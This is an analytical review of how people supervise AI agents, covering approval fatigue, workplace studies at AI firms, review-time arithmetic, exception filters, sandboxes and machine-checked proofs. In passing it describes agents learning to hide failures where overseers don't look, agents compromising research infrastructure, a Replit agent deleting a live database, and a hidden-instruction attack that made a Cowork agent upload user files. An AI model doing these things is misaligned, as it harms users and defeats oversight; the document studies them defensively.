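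A second experiment suggests that the number of requests is only part of the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused each action individually. Others first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

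The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 11, but they didn't reduce the number of bad approvals. People who decided on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. People with rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The rules may not have made people more lenient, because the two groups' experiences differed in several ways and this part of the analysis was exploratory.

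The evidence for fatigue comes mostly from the field. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests. Neither paper can show how much a person's error rate rises between the tenth request and the three-hundredth, and the laboratory sessions were too short to measure it.

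### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation." As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice, and is therefore least prepared when the machine fails and someone has to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the same way when people oversee AI agents.

On this account, people who leave the work to an agent have fewer chances to look for evidence, compare explanations and question their own conclusions, so their judgement weakens. Because they seldom intervene, they also lose track of what the agent is doing. They then approve more of its actions without much thought. If developers treat these approvals as signs of success when they train the next version, the agent may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, which people will examine even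 less. An agent that can predict which parts of its work its overseer won't inspect could also learn to confine its failures to those parts.

Experiments support the early part of this argument. Automation bias is well established, as is anchoring, the tendency to agree with a system's answer when you see it before forming your own. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Besides the research on older automation, Mitchell and colleagues rely on self-reports and on an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model had lower brain connectivity. That experiment involved writing rather than supervision, and we can't infer from brain connectivity how many errors someone would miss. The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a potential loop.

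None of the experiments on agents described above followed supervisors for months, so they can't measure skill loss. In the Python study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent failures, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. If years of delegation reduced advanced programmers to an intermediate level, they might fix about a third fewer. However, the study compared different people, and only seven of them were advanced.

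In the short run, the participants got better at catching errors. They fixed 28% of silent failures in the first three jobs and 51% in the last three, after the researchers showed them how their earlier solutions had performed. Most supervisors don't get this feedback, because nobody tells them when they have approved a silent failure.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a document to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The Python study gives their reply some support, since people who often used agents were no better at finding defects than people who rarely did. But the improvement after feedback suggests that people can adapt if they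 learn about their mistakes.

Others think that better tools and clearer explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no display can remove the fatigue of a long shift. The experiments are consistent with both views. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, fuller information substantially reduced unsafe approvals. The new display tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, however, made people more confident without helping them catch more wrong answers.

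The last objection is that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents and that current rules still require oversight. They add that training on human preferences also depends on human judgement, which they believe is weakening.

A more modest version of the objection is harder to answer. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 10% of jobs to 1%, and its supervisor grows complacent and catches a tenth of the errors instead of half. Missed errors still fall from 5 per hundred jobs to 0.9. Bainbridge's irony can therefore be true of the supervisor while the firm's results improve. But if the firm responds by giving the supervisor ten times as many jobs, 9 errors get through where 5 did before.

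### The missing experiment on the number of agents

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of AI agents that one person supervises and measured how many errors the person missed. *Symbiotic AI* (2025) listed the number of agents a person can supervise at once as an open question. In most later experiments, each person dealt with one agent or one finished piece of work at a time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people run three tasks at once in their first study, but no group ran a single task for comparison.

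ParallelPilot comes closest to measuring whether people miss more errors when they supervise more agents. With its dashboard, developers completed tickets 63% faster than with the comparison tools and ran an average of one more agent at their busiest. But the experiment varied only the tools, and developers chose how many agents to run. People who choose their own number may add agents when the work is easy, so even a record of the errors they missed wouldn't show how an extra agent affects that number.

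A suitable experiment would have the same people supervise one, three and six agents at different times, plant a known number of errors in similar work, and count how many they missed. It would have to run for days rather than an hour, with errors about as rare as in ordinary work. It should also record the harm from each missed error, because a supervisor with six agents may catch the serious ones and let the trivial ones go.

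Without such an experiment, nobody can give a tested maximum number of agents per person, even for one kind of work. We also don't know whether supervisors get gradually worse as they take on more agents or cope well up to some number and then fail abruptly. Queueing theory predicts how long agents will wait for attention, but not whether a hurried supervisor will notice a wrong price. A firm that moves from three agents per person to six and sees its output double can't tell from these experiments whether its supervisors still catch the same share of errors. To find out, it would have to plant errors or recheck a sample of the work they approved.

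## Records and interviews from firms that run many agents

The experiments on people checking agents mostly lasted an hour or two and involved one agent at a time. Employees of AI companies have supervised agents every working day for months. Their employers have logged much of this, including how long the agents ran, how often people stepped in and how much work got done.

The most detailed account is *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, from October 2026. Wilmers and colleagues used the company's employment records, logs of AI use, output figures for various jobs, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars and interviewers' assessments of job applicants. They also interviewed 17 employees. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a long summary for Korean programmers, explains how Wilmers and colleagues calculated each figure.

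### Agent-hours

Anthropic's ratio of six agent-hours to one employee hour covers interactive agents, which an employee starts and directs, but not agents that run entirely by themselves. According to Park, the count sums the hours of all subagents and excludes waits of more than 30 minutes. The researchers assumed that each employee works 40 hours a week. If employees actually work 50 hours, the ratio is 4.8 to one.

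The ratio includes subagents' work, so an employee may have fewer than six agents to watch. If a lawyer starts one session and the agent divides a contract review among eight subagents that work for half an hour each, the log gains at least four agent-hours, but the lawyer has only one conversation to follow.

The ratio in Anthropic's research organisation was 19 to 1. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday for OpenAI's research organisation in mid-August. This difference may not mean that researchers at Anthropic supervise six times as many agents. OpenAI's figures cover most but not all of its agents, and its research organisation includes managers and people who build infrastructure. The companies may also count subagents differently.

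Averages also hide large differences between colleagues. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at public prices, while the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 each. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November some were using up to $23,000 a day. Spending is only a rough guide to the number of agents, but the typical researcher probably supervises much less than the average suggests, and a few supervise far more.

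### Waiting for a person

In Anthropic's interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck, and Quiroz-Gutierrez illustrates this with the waiting figure. But agents may wait even when their supervisor isn't overloaded.

Agents can spend 80% of their time waiting whether or not the person supervising them has time to spare. Suppose a programmer has one agent, which works for a minute and then waits four minutes while she reads its answer and thinks. Someone else starts an agent that works for 12 minutes, stops with a question, and waits 48 minutes for him to return from a meeting. A third person has ten agents, each of which works for six minutes and then needs three minutes of his time. He gets back to each agent every half hour, so it waits for 24 minutes out of every 30, but unlike the other two people,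 he has no time to spare.

Meetings may well account for some of the waiting at Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and that technical staff who manage nobody spent 16% more.

The time agents spend waiting may not matter much, because a firm pays no wages for an idle agent. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex software systems, is one of the few outsiders to have examined the study closely.

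A firm could do harm by trying to cut the time agents wait for approval. The quickest ways are to approve every request immediately or to let agents continue without asking, and both remove the pause in which a person might read what an agent plans to do.

A better sign of overload would be how long urgent requests wait, but supervisors can't easily tell which requests are urgent. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children who call for help with the same urgency whether they want a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to a list of challenges that Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues drew up more than twenty years ago. They argued that an automated system can't work well in a team unless it takes account of what the people are doing and thinking. Without that information, an agent will interrupt a supervisor who is handling an emergency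 to ask about formatting.

### Reading the output

Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. To estimate this, Wilmers and colleagues counted the tokens in the agents' output, which are the fragments of text that a model generates. They treated each token as three quarters of a word and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups:

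| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At this speed, a person can read 300,000 words in half a working week. The agents of a single engineer or researcher produce about 6.4 million words a week, which would take more than the week's 168 hours to read.

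Nobody needs to read all of it. A lawyer checking a contract needs the final version and perhaps the agent's sources, but not six earlier drafts. But 250 words a minute is a speed for fairly easy prose, and reading is only part of checking. For example, the 43 hours for finance staff don't include time to open an invoice and compare it with the payment.

We can conclude that engineers and finance staff leave much of the output unread. We can't tell from this how much checking it needs, since a two-line answer can take an hour to verify.

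### Managing agents as a job

Wilmers and colleagues use the term "meta-work" for work on the agents themselves rather than on the task at hand. Its share of employees' interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%. They measured this by running an automatic classifier on one-line summaries of 2,000 sampled chats. The classifier labeled a chat as meta-work if it was about writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning or reviewing the work of other agents, building dashboards and monitoring, or documenting how to work with agents.

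The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%. In examples from the study that Hochstein mentions, employees had built an agent to sort requests from other agents, given agents performance reviews, and had one agent repeatedly review another's output.

This figure is a share of sessions, not of working hours, so it is only a loose measure of supervision. An engineer who spends an afternoon reading an agent's code in an editor adds no sessions, while a colleague who asks Claude to write a reusable instruction adds one in ten minutes. The increase may mean that agents need more and more managing. It may also reflect an investment, because one good set of instructions can save time in hundreds of later sessions.

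### More output, and a test of its quality

In August 2026 Anthropic's engineers submitted about five times as many code changes per person as in December 2025. The company tripled in size within a year, so Wilmers and colleagues tried to separate the effect of agents from other causes. They followed 192 engineers who took up agents and 74 who did not, and found that the adopters added much more code afterwards. They acknowledge that engineers didn't start using agents at random times. A new project, for example, could lead someone both to try agents and to write more code.

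Other departments also produced more. But the accounts department's output includes every invoice processed, whether or not the payment was right.

For code, the researchers did look for signs of damage. They compared agent-written and human-written code that the same person had submitted in the same month to the same part of the company's software. They measured how much of each people deleted within 90 days, how much they removed in bug fixes, and how often they explicitly reversed a change. Park reports no difference in how often people deleted or reversed the two kinds of code.

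This is more reassuring than the growth in output, because engineers tend to delete bad code. But if the share of faulty changes stays the same while the number of changes grows fivefold, engineers have five times as many faulty changes to find. The comparison could also miss a general decline in care, because an engineer with too much to review may become careless about both her own code and the agents', and the two would still look alike.

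Park adds that Anthropic was studying itself and published only totals and charts, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

The study also found that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% by 2026, and that hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy. About a third of machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Hochstein objects that senior engineers start out as junior ones. If it takes years of practice to recognise bad work, firms may be reducing the number of people who could supervise agents in ten years.

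### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a much larger group of people, including the company's customers. The researchers analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other agents customers built on Anthropic's models. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the interactions instead of reading them themselves.

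Claude Code normally asks for permission before each action, but users can let it run without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

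Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this account, but they also fit others. Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more help.

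The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data on approvals cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Many of the beginners probably never became heavy users, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect who kept using the product.

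People often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they correct the agent or give it missing context in about 3% of turns.

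The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. Most often, in 35% of these stops, it offers the user a choice between approaches. Only 11% are requests for approval. Such questions can save a supervisor a lot of watching, but they don't help when the agent fails without reporting it.

Anthropic staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better agents would explain both changes. However, Claude judged whether each task had succeeded and could have counted some silent failures as successes.

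On the public interface through which customers connect their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Only 0.8% of the nearly one million actions sampled, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer).

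Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action. The company sells agents, and approvals slow them down, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But the laboratory experiments also give little reason to trust step-by-step approval.

Firms also can't use a person's acceptance rate to judge how carefully that person reads requests. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful person accepts 97% and someone who clicks without looking accepts 100%. The person who clicks without looking may have started out careful. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic writes that Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with it, far longer than the approval experiments lasted.

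### Success rates and the checking load

In the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), Udinmwen reports that agents working without human help finished 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model.

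These rates make a large difference to a supervisor. Suppose she checks every result, accepts all the good ones and discards the failures she notices, but misses one failure in five. If p is the success rate and m is the share of failures she misses, she has to make 1/p checks for each good result. The share of bad work among the results she accepts is

(1 − p)m ÷ (p + (1 − p)m)

| Success rate | Checks per good result | Bad work among accepted results |
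|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.0 | 38% |
| 46% | 2.2 | 19% |
| 79% | 1.3 | 5% |
| 95% | 1.1 | 1% |

If she supervised an agent that writes inference code, she would read four results for every good one, and more than a third of the results she accepted would still be wrong. If she took the same care with an agent that checks training runs, one in twenty accepted results would be wrong.

She might repair the failures instead of discarding them. If she notices every failure, she spends 15 minutes checking each task and another hour repairing each one that failed. That averages 60 minutes per task at a 25% success rate, 47 minutes at 46% and 28 minutes at 79%, so she could handle 8, 10 or 17 tasks in an eight-hour day. Even with a perfect agent, she could handle only 32 if she still checked every task.

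The arithmetic assumes all failures are equally easy to notice, which is unlikely. A crash takes no effort to detect, while a wrong result in a tidy table may take an hour. Two agents that each have a 46% success rate could therefore need very different amounts of supervision.

An agent that succeeds 79% of the time may also be more dangerous than one that succeeds 25% of the time. Hardly anyone would use the weaker agent's work without checking it, but a busy person may be tempted to skip the check with the stronger one. If they do, 21% of the accepted work is wrong instead of 5%.

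In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. That figure excludes tasks whose outcome the company's classifier couldn't determine, and a human supervisor would probably find many of those tasks hard to judge too.

### What supervisors describe

Supervisors take shortcuts that are hard to see in a log. Some of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, and the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* clicked through familiar requests. A firm's records would show a completed test run or an approval with a name and time, either of which would look like supervision.

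Interviews can show that a shortcut exists, but samples this small can't show how common it is. The people who take it also can't say how many errors it lets through, because they can't count errors they didn't notice.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers more employers, with 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. If a company hires fewer people while its agents do more, each employee will have more agent work to check. Reorganising could give someone time for this checking, or it could remove the people who used to do it.

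The researchers also distinguish automation that managers introduce from experiments that employees start themselves. Managers can decide in advance who will check an agent they introduce. An employee who sets one up to help with her own work is usually its only supervisor, so she has the conflict of interest that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

All 58 companies use Claude, so the interviews probably include few firms that tried agents and gave up because supervising them took too long.

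Incident reports show what happens when supervision fails, but they have a similar selection problem. Of the 290 file-mishandling reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 105 involved user review and 80 involved automatic approval. These counts don't show that automatic approval is safer, because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind ended without trouble, and people may be more likely to report some incidents than others. The 105 cases do show that damage can occur even when a user reviews an agent's work.

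### Errors that nobody recorded

A firm can learn little about how well it supervises agents from how much it produces, as OpenAI's records for the summer of 2026 illustrate. On 20 July, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Yet in August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025.

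Interruptions, deleted code and incident reports are better evidence of how well people supervise agents, but they only capture problems that somebody noticed. Suppose supervisors at two firms each record ten serious errors a month. Their records would look the same even if agents at the first firm made eleven such errors and agents at the second made a hundred. If supervisors at the second firm grew tired and recorded only five, its agents would seem to have improved.

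The fall in interventions at Anthropic, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, is ambiguous in the same way. Agents may have made fewer mistakes, or supervisors may have paid less attention. Rechecking approved work would distinguish the two explanations, provided the second reviewer didn't know the first reviewer's decision.

### Firms outside AI and software

The detailed records come mainly from two companies that build the agents their staff use. One of them, Anthropic, produced the employment study, the autonomy study, the interviews at 58 companies and an earlier survey of 132 of its own engineers and researchers, supplemented by 53 interviews (Anthropic, 2025). Its employees probably know more than most people about how AI models fail, and they are under unusual pressure to use these models. One described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything.

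Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy because it has reorganised its work so thoroughly around AI. Agents at Anthropic work in shared Slack channels, and the study describes private work in direct messages and unlogged meetings as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". Some firms, such as law firms and hospitals, can't fully adopt this arrangement because they have to keep much of their work private even from other staff.

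Programming is also easier to check than most work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in the autonomy study, and no other field had more than a few per cent. Anthropic notes that people can run code to see whether it works, while verifying what an agent has done in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. A clinic could have much more checking to do than a software company with the same number of agent-hours per employee.

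Of the people in these records, Anthropic's lawyers and accountants most closely resemble supervisors in an ordinary office. Wilmers and colleagues counted the contracts and invoices these staff processed, but tested the quality of the work only for code.

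## How one person can divide limited review time

A supervisor who can't read everything her agents do has to choose what to read. Suppose she has 20 agents, each takes 100 actions an hour, such as sending an email, changing a file or entering a payment, and one action in a thousand contains a serious error. Together, the agents take 2,000 actions and make two serious errors an hour. She can examine 60 actions an hour, at a minute each. If she picks them at random, she sees about 3% of the errors, or one every 17 hours. With 40 agents, she would see about 1.5% of the errors.

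She can do better by choosing which actions to examine, or by limiting the harm that unexamined actions can do. The figures are invented, and are based at first on the assumption that she recognises every error she looks at, which people in the experiments often failed to do.

Most agent products already offer some help with dividing review time. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what an agent can access, 15 ask for approval as the agent works, and 14 let users write rules for it. They judge that no method yet combines low effort for the user with strong protection.

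### Approving every action

If every action needs approval, 20 agents send the supervisor 2,000 requests an hour, which leaves 1.8 seconds for each. If she spends a full minute on each request, she can approve only 60 an hour, or three per agent. Even a single agent makes 100 requests an hour, more than she can review at that pace.

In practice, people tend to speed up their reviews. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests, and that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the product's launch. Wang and colleagues say that one instruction to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of requests. They compare this with browser security warnings, which users click through unread more than 90% of the time.

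In the example, 999 of every 1,000 requests deserve approval. Someone who approves them all without reading them makes only two mistakes an hour and may not hear about either for weeks.

Approval also can't prevent what happens before the approval request appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a malicious project run code before the user agreed to trust its folder.

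### Approving the plan

A supervisor can instead approve an agent's plan for a whole task and let it carry out the steps, so her load depends on the number of tasks. If each agent takes 100 actions an hour and a task takes 50, 20 agents present 40 plans an hour. At three minutes per plan, she can read only 20 of them, enough for ten agents. If a task takes 500 actions, she has time for 100 agents, but each approval covers ten times as many actions that she never sees.

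By reading an agent's plan, a supervisor can catch a misunderstanding, such as an intention to send a payment reminder to every customer instead of only those who are late. The supervisor can't tell from the plan whether the agent will make a mistake later, such as copying the wrong amount into one of the reminders.

Plans also go out of date. Wang and colleagues point out that users can't list every permission in advance, because new sub-goals emerge and conditions change while the agent works. Requiring the agent to ask for approval of each change increases the number of requests again, but without that requirement, the plan the supervisor approved no longer describes the work.

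There is little direct evidence on how many errors people catch this way.

### Approving only risky actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. The gate blocks some actions, lets low-risk ones through, and sends the rest to a person.

This can greatly reduce the load. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% seemed irreversible. At that rate, 20 agents would send the supervisor 16 requests an hour, and it would take 75 agents to fill her hour. But the share depends on the job. If one action in ten were a payment, 20 agents would send her 200 requests an hour.

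Companies that sell agents have adopted versions of this gate. OpenAI designed Operator, its web-browsing agent, to ask for confirmation before actions with real consequences, require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuse some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back for the person to change its details, and LangChain's software lets a person approve, edit or reject each action. Singapore's guidance for firms recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user specifies. Several developers also favour relaxing the requirements as an agent proves reliable. Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them together, which would reduce the number that need approval in advance.

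Many companies use similar gates, which shows that the gates are practical to build but doesn't show how many errors they stop. Errors in reversible actions still get through, and being able to undo a mistake doesn't help if nobody notices it. The gate can also misclassify an action that looks harmless by itself, such as sending the auditor a file of raw invoices under an ordinary name, as in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

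Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases that describes the consequence of an action as well as the command. It shows the user's original instruction word for word, then the exact file and recipient, then a sentence explaining that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that sentence. The screen doesn't label the action as a violation, so the reviewer still has to judge it.

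The twenty people who used this screen approved 24% of unsafe requests. The approval rate was 55% with the short description and 33% with a full log of the same facts. After adjustment, the difference between the log and the new screen could plausibly be zero. The new screen was somewhat faster than the log, with a median time of 33 seconds.

At 33 seconds each, the supervisor could decide on her 16 irreversible actions in about nine minutes. But people using the screen still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests and rejected 14% of the harmless ones. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, they did no better than with the log. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, though they haven't yet tested this.

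### Inspecting exceptions

Under management by exception, subordinates handle ordinary cases and the manager sees only unusual ones. With agents, the firm needs a filter to pick out the unusual cases, such as a set of rules, a statistical test or another AI model. The filter's hit rate is the share of errors it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions it flags.

Suppose the filter has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Each hour, the supervisor receives

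2 × 0.80 + 1,998 × 0.02 ≈ 42 flags

She can examine all of them, so she sees 80% of the errors instead of 3%. Only one flag in 26 is a real error, because sound actions are so much more common. The false-alarm rate therefore largely determines how many agents she can supervise:

| False-alarm rate | Flags an hour from 20 agents | Errors she sees | Most agents whose flags she can read in full |
|---|---|---|---|
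| 1% | 22 | 80% | 55 |
| 2% | 42 | 80% | 28 |
| 5% | 102 | 47% | 11 |
| 10% | 201 | 24% | 5 |

Even the filter in the last row is eight times better than random checking, but a supervisor who reads 125 false alarms for each real error may well stop reading carefully.

Hossain and colleagues tested a filter of this kind, a program that records which sources each file is derived from and compares the agent's next action with the user's instructions. It flagged 107 of 120 violations (89%) and 5 of 120 harmless actions (4%). In eight cases, it reported too little evidence to decide.

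Nearly every flag in that test was correct because half the actions were violations. If only one action in a thousand were a serious error, the same rates would produce about 85 flags an hour, of which fewer than two would be real. The supervisor could read 60 of those flags and would see about 63% of the errors. This estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate, which is very uncertain because it is based on five cases.

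A firm can also let the filter block actions without waiting for a person. In the researchers' simulations with two small language models, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 46% to 5%, but the agents completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases that the program can't decide.

A filter can work well and still miss most errors of one kind. When the researchers removed the filter's memory of earlier steps, it detected only 16 of the 80 violations that depended on those steps, down from 69. It also raised slightly fewer false alarms, so a supervisor might have thought it had improved.

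Suppose half of the serious errors in the example are payments for goods that never arrived, which the filter can't detect because it has no delivery records. It still flags 80% of the other errors, but the supervisor now sees only 40% of all serious errors. The number of flags falls from about 42 an hour to 41, which she won't notice. One payment error gets through every hour, and neither reading the flags more carefully nor having a second person read them would catch it.

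### Sampling at random

The supervisor can find such a gap by checking some of the actions that the filter hasn't flagged. If she spends her 19 spare checks an hour on these, she will find one of the payment errors about every 100 hours. By then about 100 such errors will have gone through, but one example may be enough for the firm to connect the filter to its delivery records.

Random sampling is also the best way to learn how often agents make mistakes. Suppose she spends four weeks reviewing only randomly sampled actions and finds ten serious errors in 9,600. The true rate is then probably between 0.5 and 1.9 per thousand. This precision depends on how many actions she reviews and hardly at all on how many the agents take, so she could measure the overall error rate of 200 agents just as well while reviewing only 0.3% of their work.

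In those four weeks, her 20 agents make about 320 serious errors. Examining a sample of actions before they take effect prevents ten of these errors and lets 310 through, while examining the sample afterward measures the error rate but prevents none of the errors in it. Sampling reduces later errors only if somebody uses the findings to change the agents' instructions, tools or limits.

Sampling offers even less protection against rare disasters. If one action in a million would ruin the firm, her agents will take such an action about once every twelve and a half weeks on average, and she has a 3% chance of sampling it. A clean record offers little reassurance either, because to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, she would need to examine about three million actions without finding a disaster, which would take 25 years.

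A sample also can't measure errors that the reviewer fails to recognise. If she spots only 39% of errors, the share of silent failures that people fixed in the Python study, she will estimate a rate of about 0.4 per thousand actions when the true rate is one. She also can't easily compare her agents. In four weeks she examines about 480 actions by each and expects to find one error for every two agents, far too few to tell whether differences between agents are due to chance.

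### Setting limits in advance

A firm can also limit what its agents can do by running them in a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment in which they work freely. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code that restricts both the folders in which the agent can change files and the servers it can contact. Both restrictions are necessary, because an agent that can reach any server could leak files, and one that can change any file could break out of the sandbox. The user receives a permission request only when the agent tries to cross a boundary.

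Anthropic found that this reduced permission prompts by 84%. The same reduction in the example would leave 320 requests an hour from 20 agents, still more than five times what the supervisor can examine. She could properly supervise three agents, whereas before she couldn't keep up with even one. The 84% figure doesn't show whether users judged the remaining requests any better.

One set of limits can apply to every copy of an agent, but different kinds of agent need different limits, and the number of requests to exceed them still grows with the number of agents.

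A sandbox can limit the damage from the two serious errors an hour, but it doesn't make them less frequent. An agent without the password to the live database can't delete it, though the agent can still write a faulty program or put a wrong figure in a report inside the sandbox. Anthropic also warns in its product documentation that an agent with network access can leak any data it can read.

Anthropic gives an example involving Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork's sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to function. Outside researchers demonstrated an attack using a malicious file that contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox worked as designed, but its designers hadn't considered everything an agent could do through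 an approved address.

Limits can also stop a harmful action that a person has unknowingly requested. In an internal security exercise, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to give Claude Code what looked like routine instructions. They included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic concludes that only restrictions on files and network traffic could have prevented this, since the instructions came from the user.

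Firms tend to loosen limits on agents over time. Wang and colleagues note that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's powers and that products have no systematic way to narrow them again. They attribute the Replit agent's deletion of a live database to permissions that gave it write access during development work.

Fixed limits matter more for office workers than for programmers, who can often tell what a command will do. Anthropic doesn't expect most users of Claude Cowork to know this, so it runs the agent's code inside a separate virtual computer, where the agent can reach only the folders the user has chosen. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them.

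### Combining the methods

These methods catch different errors, so a supervisor can divide her time among them. If she is busy no more than 70% of the time, the threshold from the vehicle experiments, she can make 42 checks an hour. With 14 agents, she could use about 11 for irreversible actions, 29 for flags from the filter with a 2% false-alarm rate, and two for a random sample.

Suppose the approvals and flags together show her 80% of the serious errors. In an eight-hour day, about two errors get through if she recognises all the ones she sees, and nearly six if she recognises 60% of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage an error can do within the agents' limits.

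### Results that a computer can check

Some results need almost no human review because a computer can check whether they are correct. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest example so far, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026, staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that translated it in 24 days into 43.1 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs.

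Someone reading the Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups at one line a second, eight hours a day, would need about six years to finish. Nobody has to, because Lean includes a kernel, a small program that checks proofs. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes another project on the same theorem, calls it a "small trusted kernel". Cureton, Ilin and colleagues confirm in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the kernel checked every logical step. If an agent makes an invalid step, the check fails and the agent can try again without taking up anyone's time. In the formula for a supervisor's span, the checking time per unit of work therefore falls almost to zero.

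Axiom's staff spent their time on work that the kernel couldn't do. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), they first divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. The agents then found 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments. The most serious was in a 1986 proof by John Walter, for which the agents produced a counterexample. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification. The mathematicians devised another route, and the agents proved the new result it required.

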